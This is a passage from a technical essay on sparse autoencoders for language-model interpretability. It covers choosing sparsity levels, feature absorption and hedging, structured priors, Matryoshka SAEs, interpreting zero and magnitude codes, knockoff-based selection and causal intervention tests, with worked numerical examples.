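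The best L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with only 25 latents on data with 50 features, the best L0 was about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present in each input. Even at that setting, the latents contained some of the missing features. An L0 that suits a dictionary of 32,768 atoms may therefore be too low for a larger one.

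A single average L0 can also be too low for some latents and too high for others. On Gemma, some latents appeared cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others appeared more mixed. The natural remedy is to fit a separate presence rate for each feature, which would also determine the overall L0.

Setting k too low does seem to do more damage than setting it too high, and the results in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fit that finding. Four designs all recovered the directions in SynthSAEBench better with k = 100 than with k = 20, although 20 is closer to the true L0 of 34. TopK's average cosine with the true features rose from 0.644 to 0.825. The comparison included no value near 34, so it can't show that overshooting is harmless.

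### Choosing a value in practice

Since no single measure is reliable, it makes sense to use several to narrow the range:

1. Fix the layer, the training text and the dictionary size. Train BatchTopK or JumpReLU SAEs at widely spaced values of L0, such as 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800, with at least three seeds each.
2. Plot the average absolute cosine between atoms. Discard the low values at which it rises sharply.
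3. Measure how many latents stay in use, reappear in other seeds and remain active on paraphrases. Discard the high values at which these shares collapse.
4. Compare the remaining SAEs on labelled text, reporting precision and recall separately. Repeat each test with new random seeds, because Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that standard SAE benchmarks are noisy and that two of their measures should not be used at all.
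5. Repeat the test with artificial features at each remaining L0, and check whether their latents turn on at the right rates, including for weak and rare features.
6. For the final run, start above the chosen L0 and lower it gradually, since a low start can leave latents permanently mixed.
7. Repeat the main analysis at the lowest and highest values that passed. A conclusion that holds at only one of them depends on the choice of L0.

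## Handling features that occur together

Features that tend to occur on the same inputs have coefficients that are correlated across activations, whatever the angle between their atoms. This is different from the textbook regression problem of correlated predictors, which are columns of data that rise and fall together. In sparse coding, the equivalent of correlated predictors is a pair of atoms with a high cosine. Ordinary regression has no counterpart to correlated coefficients, because it has only one list of coefficients, not one per activation.

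For example, the feature for the word "short" never occurs without the feature for words that start with S, but their atoms could be perpendicular. The features for two languages could have similar atoms but almost never occur on the same token.

Correlated coefficients and non-orthogonal atoms can produce the same correlations between the entries of an activation. Without noise, the activation x = Dz has covariance matrix D Cov(z) Dᵀ. If two features have atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their coefficients have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, this matrix has ones on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. Atoms at 15 and 75 degrees, which have a cosine of 0.5, give the same matrix when their coefficients have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. Inputs that contain only one of the features distinguish the two cases, but such inputs may be rare or missing.

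Similar atoms mainly make it harder to find the right code, as the irrepresentable condition shows for the lasso. Co-occurrence can also distort the atoms themselves, partly because the L0 and L1 penalties and most simple priors treat presences as independent.

### Absorption

Suppose a parent feature has the atom (1, 0), a child feature has the atom (0, 1), and the child occurs only with the parent. An SAE with two latents could learn these atoms. It could also keep the parent's atom and replace the child's with a merged atom, (0.71, 0.71), that contains both. Each code below rebuilds its input exactly:

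| Parent, child magnitudes | Second atom | Code | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | Child | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | Merged | (0, 1.41) | 1 | 1.41 |
| 1.5, 1 | Child | (1.5, 1) | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1.5, 1 | Merged | (0.5, 1.41) | 2 | 1.91 |

When both magnitudes are 1, using the merged atom gives a lower penalty under both L0 and L1, and the parent's latent is inactive even though the parent is present, which is called feature absorption. When the parent's magnitude is 1.5, the L0 penalties are equal, but the L1 penalty is still lower with the merged atom.

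More generally, let the parent have magnitude a and the child b, and let the merged atom contain r parts of the parent for each part of the child. The parent's latent then only has to supply a − rb, and the L1 saving is

b(1 + r − √(1 + r²))

This is positive for every r above zero and grows with r. Since a − rb can't be negative, exact reconstruction limits r to the smallest parent-to-child ratio in the data. An L1 penalty should therefore cause full absorption when the ratio is constant and partial absorption when it varies. If the parent can be arbitrarily weak relative to the child, a merged atom can lower the penalty only by introducing some reconstruction error.

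A count penalty favours merging only if merging saves a whole latent. If the parent's magnitude is 1 + e and the child's is 1, the merged atom alone leaves a squared error of e²/2. Using it alone lowers the total loss when e²/2 is less than λ, the penalty for one more latent. At a parent magnitude of 1.5 the error is 0.125, so a count penalty below that gives a tie between the merged and true atoms, which does nothing to protect the true ones. Merging also helps TopK when k is too small, because a latent saved on one feature can represent another.

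A spike-and-slab prior with independent switches can also favour absorption. Suppose the parent is present on 25% of inputs, the child on 5%, and all magnitudes are 1. With the presence rates set to match each dictionary, the model predicts:

| Input | True share | Separate atoms | Merged atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 75% | 71.25% | 76% |
| Parent alone | 20% | 23.75% | 19% |
| Parent and child | 5% | 1.25% | 4% |
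| Combination that never occurs | 0% | 3.75% | 1% |

The merged dictionary fits better, with an average log-likelihood of −0.699 against −0.761, because its two latents are closer to independent. It would fit less well if the features' magnitudes varied separately, since a single merged coefficient can't represent both.

### Absorption in small experiments

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an L1 SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features of magnitude 1. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only with another (its parent), the SAE absorbed the parent completely but still learned the two unrelated features correctly.

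They then let the parent's magnitude vary. With both features at 1.00, the parent's latent activated at 0.22 and the child's at 1.27. With the parent at 0.90, the latents activated at 0.12 and 1.27, and with the parent at 0.75, at 0 and 1.26. The formulas above give almost exactly these numbers with r = 0.78. In the first case, the parent's latent is correctly on, but its magnitude is too small by a factor of more than four.

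Imperfect co-occurrence can still lower a latent's activation. When the parent feature accompanied the child 95% of the time, the parent's latent had an activation of 1.00 when the parent occurred alone and 0.67 when the child was also present. Weaker correlation may be harmless if there are enough latents. In *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), an SAE with two latents perfectly recovered two features when one was present in 40% of the other's occurrences.

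*A is for Absorption* also found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty. The data had 12 features, with an average of 2.14 present at a time, and k limited the SAE to an average of 2 active latents. Absorption reduced the average number needed to 1.9, just within the limit. This agrees with the prediction for a tight limit, but it doesn't show whether a BatchTopK SAE would also absorb features with a looser one.

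### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues used spelling to test language models because the parent feature, a token's first letter, is easy to check. They trained linear classifiers to read the first letter from Gemma-2-2B's activations, then looked for latents that also detected it. In one SAE, a latent seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activated instead. Its atom had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

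Switching off the "short" latent strongly affected the model's preference for S as the answer, but this effect disappeared if the S direction was first removed from the latent's atom. This is good evidence that the model used the absorbed S component, and that the component wasn't just a geometric coincidence.

Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The measure used probably understates the problem, because it counts a case only when the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent has by far the largest effect. It therefore misses partial absorption, which should be the usual form when magnitudes vary.

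Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a different loss, in which several children disappear into one shared atom. Each child's atom is v + αrᵢ, where v is the parent's direction and the rᵢ are perpendicular directions that distinguish the children. These atoms are therefore similar as well as correlated in their codes. When k children are present, separate atoms cost kλ under a count penalty, while v alone costs λ plus an error of α²k. The shared atom is cheaper when

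λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With α² = 0.5, this threshold is 1 for two children and 0.67 for four, so each child's details are easier to lose when more children occur together. The formula matched all 30 synthetic settings to within 15%, but that check compared the same two losses used to derive the formula. A better test used trained TopK SAEs, which switched within one step of the predicted k in 12 of 16 settings.

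### Hedging

Absorption requires a latent for each feature. An SAE with too few latents can instead mix part of a missing feature into the latent of a correlated one, which Chanin and colleagues call hedging. They trained single-latent SAEs on two perpendicular features, both of magnitude 1.

If the latent is on exactly when feature 1 is present, the best atom is the average input with feature 1 minus the average input without it. The atom then contains feature 2 in proportion to the difference between two presence rates:

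| Relation | Feature 2's rate with feature 1 | Rate without feature 1 | Difference | Feature 2 in the trained latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | None |
| Child of feature 1 | 20% | 0% | +0.2 | About a quarter of feature 1's share |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | +0.1 | Positive, unless the L1 penalty is strong |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | −0.1 | Negative |

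In the independent case, the decoder's offset absorbed feature 2 at its average strength of 0.2. In the child's case, the mixture is a little above 0.2 because the encoder also responds to feature 2. The leading principal component of these inputs has a ratio of 0.25, which matches the result. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't remove the mixture here, because including the child never turns the latent on for an extra input. Setting L0 too low causes similar mixing even with enough latents.

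To measure hedging in language models, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old atoms had moved along the directions of the new ones. They subtracted the movement along 64 random directions and compared each SAE with a copy that trained equally long without new latents. Hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but remained above zero at 65,536. Activations vary more along learned directions than along random ones, so the baseline is lenient and some of the remaining movement may not be hedging. In one example that fits the theory well, a new latent for CSS style sheets appeared, and the old latent that lost most of its direction was one for the HTML attribute used to link them.

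Making an SAE narrower to reduce absorption will therefore tend to increase hedging.

### What an optimal dictionary looks like

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) studies which dictionaries can be optimal under an L1 penalty, without assuming that sparse features generated the data. The theory uses the best code for each input, so it excludes the errors a one-pass encoder would make.

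Let c be the cosine between the atoms of two features that are each sometimes absent. One of Dorrell's conditions then requires that, among the inputs without feature 1, feature 2's coefficient is sometimes at least (1 − c) times its average over all inputs and sometimes at most that amount. A "labrador" feature is always zero when "dog" is absent, so the pair fails this condition unless c is 1. Absorption makes the pair stable by turning "dog" into "dog but not labrador", so that the two latents are never active together. Splitting "dog" into one latent per breed has the same effect.

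The same theory also predicts hedging, through a related condition for features left out of the dictionary. If "dog" has an atom and "labrador" doesn't, an optimal "dog" atom must contain some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular.

Dorrell tested an SAE for GPT-2 on the kind of text used in its training and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. Violations appeared when the SAE processed French, German or code. The result is little evidence about whether GPT-2 represents hierarchies, because a well-trained SAE would remove them anyway. The pairwise test is also easy to pass, since one input with a child but no parent can be enough. The example with 95% co-occurrence passes even though its SAE partly absorbed the parent.

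Absorption also doesn't go away as dictionaries grow. If two unit-norm atoms explain an input, a single atom in the input's direction always has a smaller L1 penalty. For example, if the two atoms are orthogonal and each has an activation of 1, the penalty is 2, compared with about 1.41 for the single atom. With enough latents, the optimal dictionary can have a separate atom for each distinct direction in the data. Even independent features would then merge on inputs where they occur together, so a red triangle would activate one "red triangle" atom instead of separate "red" and "triangle" atoms.

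### Independence between neighbouring inputs

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* concerns a different independence assumption. A vision model divides an image into patches, and an ordinary SAE's loss is a sum over patches. Shuffling the patches leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not favour a latent that covers a whole staircase over one that covers scattered pieces. In real activations, however, a patch's neighbours predict it better than other patches from the same image do.

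The proposed Spatial-SAE writes each patch's code as a smooth part plus a local part. It estimates the smooth part only from the neighbouring patches and penalises differences between neighbours' smooth parts. The local part accounts for what remains.

On synthetic images with known features, Spatial-SAE recovered the directions better than an ordinary SAE in every TopK and BatchTopK comparison and in 85.7% of the ReLU ones. Its reconstructions were worse in all of these comparisons. On activations from DINOv2, the best TopK latent for each labelled class reached 65.4% of a linear classifier's F1, up from 57.5%.

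Part of the gain comes from the new encoder, which sees more of the image. A synthetic comparison isolates the prior's effect by using the same encoder with and without the spatial penalty. The prior improved F1 in every case, by at most 6.9 percentage points. The study doesn't test whether a better prior on features within one patch would reduce absorption.

### Priors with shared or linked switches

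The simplest way to build co-occurrence into a spike-and-slab prior is to give a group of features one shared switch but separate magnitudes. In the earlier spike-and-slab example, with a presence rate of 1%, two perpendicular features that both give an observation of 3 each have an inclusion probability of 0.155 if their switches are separate. If they share a switch, their evidence adds up, and the probability that both are present is 0.77.

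With a shared switch, the model can no longer mark one feature as present without the other. If the observations are 0 and 4, separate switches give presence probabilities of 0.003 and 0.81, while a shared switch gives both features 0.58. A shared switch also doesn't determine the directions of features that always occur together.

A tree-structured prior allows a child's switch to be on only if its parent's is on. In the example with rates of 25% and 5%, this prior with separate atoms matches the true shares exactly. Its average log-likelihood is −0.687, which is better than the −0.699 of the merged dictionary with independent switches. However, someone has to supply the tree or learn it from the data. A single tree may also be too restrictive, since "short" is a child of both "starts with S" and "adjective".

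Penalties can use a tree too, and *A is for Absorption* suggests such hierarchical sparse coding as a possible remedy. One version of the penalty is √(z₁² + z₂²) + |z₂|, where z₁ is the parent's coefficient and z₂ the child's. When both magnitudes are 1, the penalty is 2.41 for separate atoms and 2.83 for full absorption, so full absorption no longer has the lower penalty. But the penalty is only 2.30 for a partly merged atom with r = 0.3. It should therefore prevent full absorption but still allow some partial absorption. It also shrinks magnitudes.

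A graph-structured prior links any pair of switches:

P(s) ∝ exp(Σ aᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

Here aᵢ sets how common feature i is, and the second sum runs over pairs. A link of Jᵢⱼ = 3 multiplies the odds of feature i by about 20 when feature j is present, and a negative link makes the two features less likely to occur together. With 16,384 features there are 134 million possible links, and the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1 requires a sum over every possible support. The problem is easier for Spatial-SAE because the image grid determines which patches to link. Strong links can also cause false positives, because the model can infer a feature from its usual companion when the activation contains little evidence for it.

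### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE encourages a hierarchy without specifying a tree. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) arrange the latents in a fixed order and choose several cutoffs. The latents before each cutoff have to reconstruct the activation on their own, and the training loss sums the reconstruction errors.

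Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the parent's latent, and both features are present with magnitude 1. The small dictionary leaves a squared error of 1, from the missing child, if that latent is on, and 2 if absorption has turned it off. A merged atom later in the list can't reduce this error, because the small dictionary doesn't include it.

On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and 40 active on average, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. Identifying a first letter took one latent instead of three. Explained variance fell from 72% to 70%, and training took about 50% longer. These drawbacks are modest given the large improvement, at least on the spelling task.

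The early latents form a narrow SAE, however, so they are prone to hedging. Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent's encoder weights, while absorption subtracts some, so Chanin and colleagues try to balance the two by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight. In a toy model with three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 made the effects nearly cancel. When the children had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them. On Gemma, giving each dictionary 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one beat both equal weights and an ordinary SAE on several measures. One measure scored better at higher weights, and Chanin and colleagues could not explain why.

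Ordering the latents also gives only partial protection. In Bussmann and colleagues' SAE, the last 34,816 latents are used only in the full reconstruction. If a rare parent and its children all fall in this group, no smaller dictionary keeps the parent active. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

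## Interpreting zeros and magnitudes in the fitted codes

Because of absorption, a latent can be zero on an input that contains its feature. Anyone who uses codes as data, for example to estimate how often a model represents French, therefore has to interpret the zeros as well as the positive values. One can do this in two parts, as in hurdle regression, by first modeling whether a latent is on and then how large it is when on.

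### Three explanations for a zero

The feature may be absent, it may be present but below the latent's threshold, or another latent may represent it. Take the earlier parent feature, with the atom (1, 0), and a second latent with the merged atom (0.71, 0.71). The parent's latent has a threshold of 0.5 and the encoder weights (1, −1), which keep it off when the child is present. It is zero on all three of these inputs:

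| Parent feature | Latent's score | Activation along the parent's atom | Reconstruction along it | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Present at 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Present at 1, with the child at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The score before the threshold reveals the weak feature, but it is 0 both when the parent is absent and when the merged latent represents the parent instead. The reconstruction distinguishes these two cases, because the merged latent adds 1.41 × 0.71 = 1 along the parent's atom.

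This check can mislead when atoms overlap, because an unrelated latent with a similar atom also adds to the reconstruction along the parent's atom. A label showing that the parent is present helps rule this out.

In a TopK SAE, the threshold also depends on the other latents. Huang and colleagues distinguish two ways a latent can switch off when someone paraphrases a text. Other latents can outrank it, or it can stay in the top k with a score of zero or less, so the ReLU outputs zero. The second case matters when k is large, because the kth largest score is then often negative.

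In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) looked for zeros that should not occur by comparing the latents active on a noun such as "shovel" with those active on the same noun preceded by up to five adjectives, as in "yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the original latents should mostly stay on. Across 200 such sequences, the set of active latents changed much more than the meaning did. They sort the lost latents by score, and interpret a score near zero as weak evidence for the latent and a strongly negative score as suppression. They also note that a TopK SAE with a fixed number of active latents can't pass this test, because each new latent displaces an old one.

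When one latent misses a concept, other latents in the code can still represent it. In an example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), a latent has a recall of 70% for words starting with S, but other latents account for all the words it misses. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that groups of complementary latents matched labelled attributes of birds better than single latents did, but that adding latents without checking their relevance made the match steadily worse.

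### How a threshold distorts weak magnitudes

Suppose a latent's score equals the feature's true magnitude plus noise with standard deviation 1, and the latent outputs the score whenever it exceeds 2. If the true magnitude is 1, the noise has to exceed 1, which happens 16% of the time. The average output in those cases is

1 + φ(1)/[1 − Φ(1)] = 1 + 0.242/0.159 = 2.5

The same calculation for other magnitudes gives:

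| True magnitude | Latent is on | Average when on | Average including zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (absent) | 2% | 2.37 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 16% | 2.53 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.80 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 84% | 3.29 | 2.77 |
| 4 | 98% | 4.06 | 3.96 |

The threshold avoids shrinkage for strong features but inflates the weak values it keeps, because a weak feature passes only when noise pushes it up. Including the zeros in the average doesn't correct this, because the average is then too low for every feature that is present. A ReLU with an offset of −2 would turn on for the same inputs as the threshold but record every value 2 lower.

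The threshold also makes a difference in magnitude look like a difference in presence. When the feature's true magnitude rises from 1 to 2, the latent's average value when it is on rises by only 11%, but the latent is on about three times as often. Someone who treats every zero as absence would conclude that the feature had become more common, although it was present every time.

An economist with censored data has to correct for selection bias by assuming a distribution. With an SAE, one can read the score before the threshold is applied. If labels show where the feature is present, averaging the scores over all those inputs removes the selection bias, but not any interference from overlapping atoms.

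### How often latents miss a feature that is present

Researchers usually interpret a latent by looking at texts that activate it, which gives no information about the texts it misses. To measure these misses, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 texts that activate a given latent and had a language model write ten similar texts, without giving it a description of the latent. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

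In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million latents, an automated score rated 1,347 latents highly interpretable. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Bad test texts don't seem to explain the low sensitivity. Human judges, who didn't know which texts were which, rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of actual examples. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs became wider, in seven SAE designs.

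Missed presence is probably more common than 82 in 1,347. Tian and colleagues excluded about 79% of the latents in this SAE because they were too rare or often failed on shortened versions of their own examples. Two thirds of the example texts were also those with the highest activations, so the new texts probably resembled strong cases. A latent that is on only for French recipes could also have perfect sensitivity while missing all other French, because all its examples would be French recipes.

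A latent can have low sensitivity without absorption. In the table above, a feature with a true magnitude of 1 activates its latent on 16% of inputs. If new texts are modelled on ones that activated the latent, with the same magnitude but fresh noise, the expected sensitivity is therefore 0.16. Huang and colleagues' results on GPT-2 fit this explanation. Among active latents closest to the TopK cutoff, 94.1% switched off on a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it. A value just above the cutoff is thus weak evidence that the latent will activate on a paraphrase.

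A latent may also never turn on for the feature that its atom matches. Bal tested this in the synthetic model with 22 represented features by presenting each feature alone 500 times and checking whether the latent with the best-matching atom turned on. In a poor TopK SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents never turned on, compared with 2 in a good one. The poor SAE kept 13 latents for each input, far more than the number of features present.

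Bal describes the 17 features as 77% of those that pass a standard recovery test, but only one of the 17 passes that test, which requires an absolute cosine of at least 0.90. The other 16 were poorly matched to their latents. In a later rerun with fixed computing settings, 18 features in the poor SAE passed the test, and 3 of their latents never turned on. In the good SAE, 22 features passed and 2 of their latents never turned on, the same as before.

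The two cases in the good SAE arose because features 1 and 8 had almost exactly opposite directions, so the absolute cosine matched both to the same atom. Its latent turned on every time for feature 1 and never for feature 8, which is correct for a latent that can't be negative. The test considered only the best match, so other latents may have represented feature 8. Checking the sign of the cosine would have revealed the problem without running the encoder.

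In Bal's test of a public GPT-2 SAE, 7 of 83 hand-written concepts matched an atom with an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, and the latent for one of those 7 atoms never turned on. The test is too small to estimate how often this happens.

### Whether the magnitude adds meaning

If a latent's magnitude carries no meaning, its code could be reduced to zeros and ones. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained TopK models that replace every positive latent with 1. Most of their tests used transcoders, which are like SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input. On average, the binary latents were at least as interpretable as continuous ones, but substituting the binary models into the language model increased its prediction error more than substituting the continuous models did.

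The interpretability advantage of binary latents often reversed when Quirke and colleagues weighted each latent by how often it was on. In one layer, the most common binary latent was on for over half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, while no continuous latent was on for more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suspect that training moved the information held in weak activations into these very common latents. Binary codes may therefore help someone study a random latent without helping them explain a typical token's code.

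They also describe a continuous latent whose stronger activations occurred in Python documentation and whose weakest occurred in all sorts of text. A spike-and-slab model predicts this pattern even for a perfect atom, because the feature is more likely to be absent when the observation is weak than when it is strong. So magnitude can be evidence about presence even when the feature doesn't meaningfully vary in degree.

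Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, tried to prevent very common latents by penalizing the entropy of the binary codes across a batch. Their method found more interpretable features than the SAEs they compared it with. Rounding still lost information, and they recovered some of it by combining several binary latents into one number with more levels.

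Discarding magnitudes seems to lose little when classifying whole texts. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, summed each latent's values over all tokens and replaced the sum with 1 if it exceeded 1, and with 0 otherwise. Logistic regression on these binary inputs did about as well as the best alternative they tried, which used the actual values of each token's strongest latents. However, this isn't a pure test of presence, because the binary inputs still depend on magnitude and repetition. A latent with a value of 0.3 becomes 0 if it is active on one token, but 1 if it is active at that value on four.

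Magnitude matters in some computations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code with most weights fixed at zero, and isolated the parts needed for each of 20 simple tasks. When they replaced every value in those parts with one of two levels, the models could often still do the task, but some units needed more than two. One unit had separate values for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

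One unit in a language model measures nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so a long list dilutes the signal. As this predicts, the model closed long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. Checking only whether the unit was active would not have revealed the cause of the error. The unit is part of the language model, not an SAE latent, but an SAE that reconstructs it has to preserve its differences in magnitude.

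### A two-part analysis of one latent

Because the answer differs between latents, it makes sense to test each one against a label. Suppose 1,000 texts are in French and 9,000 are not, and that a latent with a threshold of 2 gives these results:

| | French | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Latent is on | 700 texts (70%) | 205 texts (2.3%) |
| Average when on | 3.02 | 2.37 |
| Average including zeros | 2.11 | 0.05 |

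A logistic regression on all 10,000 texts estimates the effect on presence. The odds that the latent is on are 700/300 = 2.33 for French texts and 205/8,795 = 0.023 for other texts, so the odds are 100 times as high for French. A linear regression on the 905 active texts estimates the effect on magnitude, which is 0.65. The overall averages differ by 2.06, of which (0.70 − 0.023) × 2.37 = 1.61 comes from presence and 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.45 from magnitude. A measure that only counts whether the latent is on, such as the F1 score that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use in SynthSAEBench, would leave out the 0.45 from magnitude.

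The difference in magnitude still doesn't show that the latent measures degrees of Frenchness. I chose the numbers so that a single score explains them all.

If the score has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 2.52 for French texts and 0 for the others, a threshold of 2 reproduces every figure in the table. Both regressions then reflect the same difference in means, and a Tobit-like model with one index and a cutoff fits as well as the hurdle model.

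If the active French texts averaged 5 instead, the threshold couldn't explain why the latent is off for 30% of French texts, because a score with mean 5 and standard deviation 1 exceeds 2 on 99.9% of inputs. Either the feature is absent from those texts or other latents represent it. Much more variable magnitudes could also explain the zeros, but then many active values should lie just above 2.

In practice, the analysis could go as follows:

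1. Choose the latent on one half of the texts and do the analysis on the other half. Use one value per text, or allow for the fact that tokens from the same text are not independent.
2. Fit presence on all inputs, with the label and other covariates such as text length. Unless the SAE is TopK, include the number of other active latents, much as MAST includes the share of genes detected.
3. Fit magnitude on the active inputs with the same covariates.
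4. Fit the single-index model and check whether the hurdle model predicts new texts better.
5. For labelled texts on which the latent is off, examine the score, the reconstruction and the remainder along its atom.

Presence and magnitude can differ in opposite directions. *A Latent-Space Statistical Learning Framework for Semicontinuous Outcomes* (2026) warns that separately fitted models can put the same person in a low-risk group for having a loss but a high-risk group for its size. Similarly, a latent could be on less often in French text but stronger when on, and a single correlation would hide this.

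### What knockoffs control

Testing every latent against a label produces many false matches. If none of 16,384 latents is related to the label, about 819 will still appear significant at the 5% level. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, artificial copies of the latents. The copies have the same correlations as the originals, and swapping any latent with its copy should leave the joint distribution unchanged. They are made without the labels, so they contain no information about the labels beyond what the original latents provide.

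A regression then predicts the label from the originals and the copies together. Each latent's statistic W is the absolute weight on the original minus the absolute weight on its copy. For a latent that adds nothing to the prediction once the others are known, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are false. The method selects latents with W ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

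(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

This keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of selections that are false, at or below q. Enkhbayar applied the method to the 512 most active latents of a Pythia-70M SAE, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. With q = 0.1, it selected 129 latents, so at most 11 had a W at or below −t.

The guarantee concerns the average over many repetitions. It doesn't establish that at most 10% of these particular 129 latents are false, although Enkhbayar suggests it does. Nor does it establish that the other 383 are noise, since a latent may go unselected because there is too little data or because another latent carries the same information.

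The guarantee also requires the copies to have the right distribution, and Enkhbayar used a normal approximation. One of the selected latents was on for only 5.2% of inputs, whereas a normal copy is almost never exactly zero. Swapping that latent with its copy would be easy to detect, so the 10% guarantee is only approximate here. Copies that model presence and magnitude separately would fit such data better.

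### Association and intervention

Even a perfectly selected latent may have no effect on the model's output. Suppose two coordinates of an activation, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the data. A model that outputs x₁ and a model that outputs x₂ then produce identical data, and x₁ predicts the output perfectly in both. No correlation, regression or knockoff test on those data can distinguish the two models. Yet adding 1 to x₁ alone raises the first model's output by 1 and leaves the second model's output unchanged.

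In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version. If an intervention moves activations in a direction in which the data never vary, the data alone cannot rule out any size or sign for its effect. Their test groups had at most eleven prompts each, so nearly all of a typical edit lay outside the directions in which the data varied. A larger sample would cover more directions, but features that usually occur together would still be hard to separate.

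Someone with access to the model can measure the effect instead. For a small edit Δ to the activation, the output changes by approximately Δ · ∇F, where ∇F is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. Guo and colleagues compared this estimate with predictions from a regression on the latent's activity, across four language models. When they switched off single latents and the output changed, the gradient gave the right direction in 91–97% of cases and the regression in 17–35%. Part of the gap arises because the regression used only the last token, so it predicted no change for latents active only on earlier tokens, and these predictions counted as wrong.

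In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the latent most strongly associated with the task barely changed this probability, but switching off the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

The type of intervention matters too. In Bal's good SAE, the latent shared by features 1 and 8 was always off for feature 8, so switching it off had no effect on that feature. But setting it to a negative value raised feature 8's output about 310 times as much as it changed the other features on average. The gradient can also mispredict the effect of large edits. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it predicted the effect well when they added up to a latent's largest observed value, but at five times that value its error was more than half the actual effect for most latents. For a large edit, the reliable test is to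 make the edit at the intended size and measure the output.
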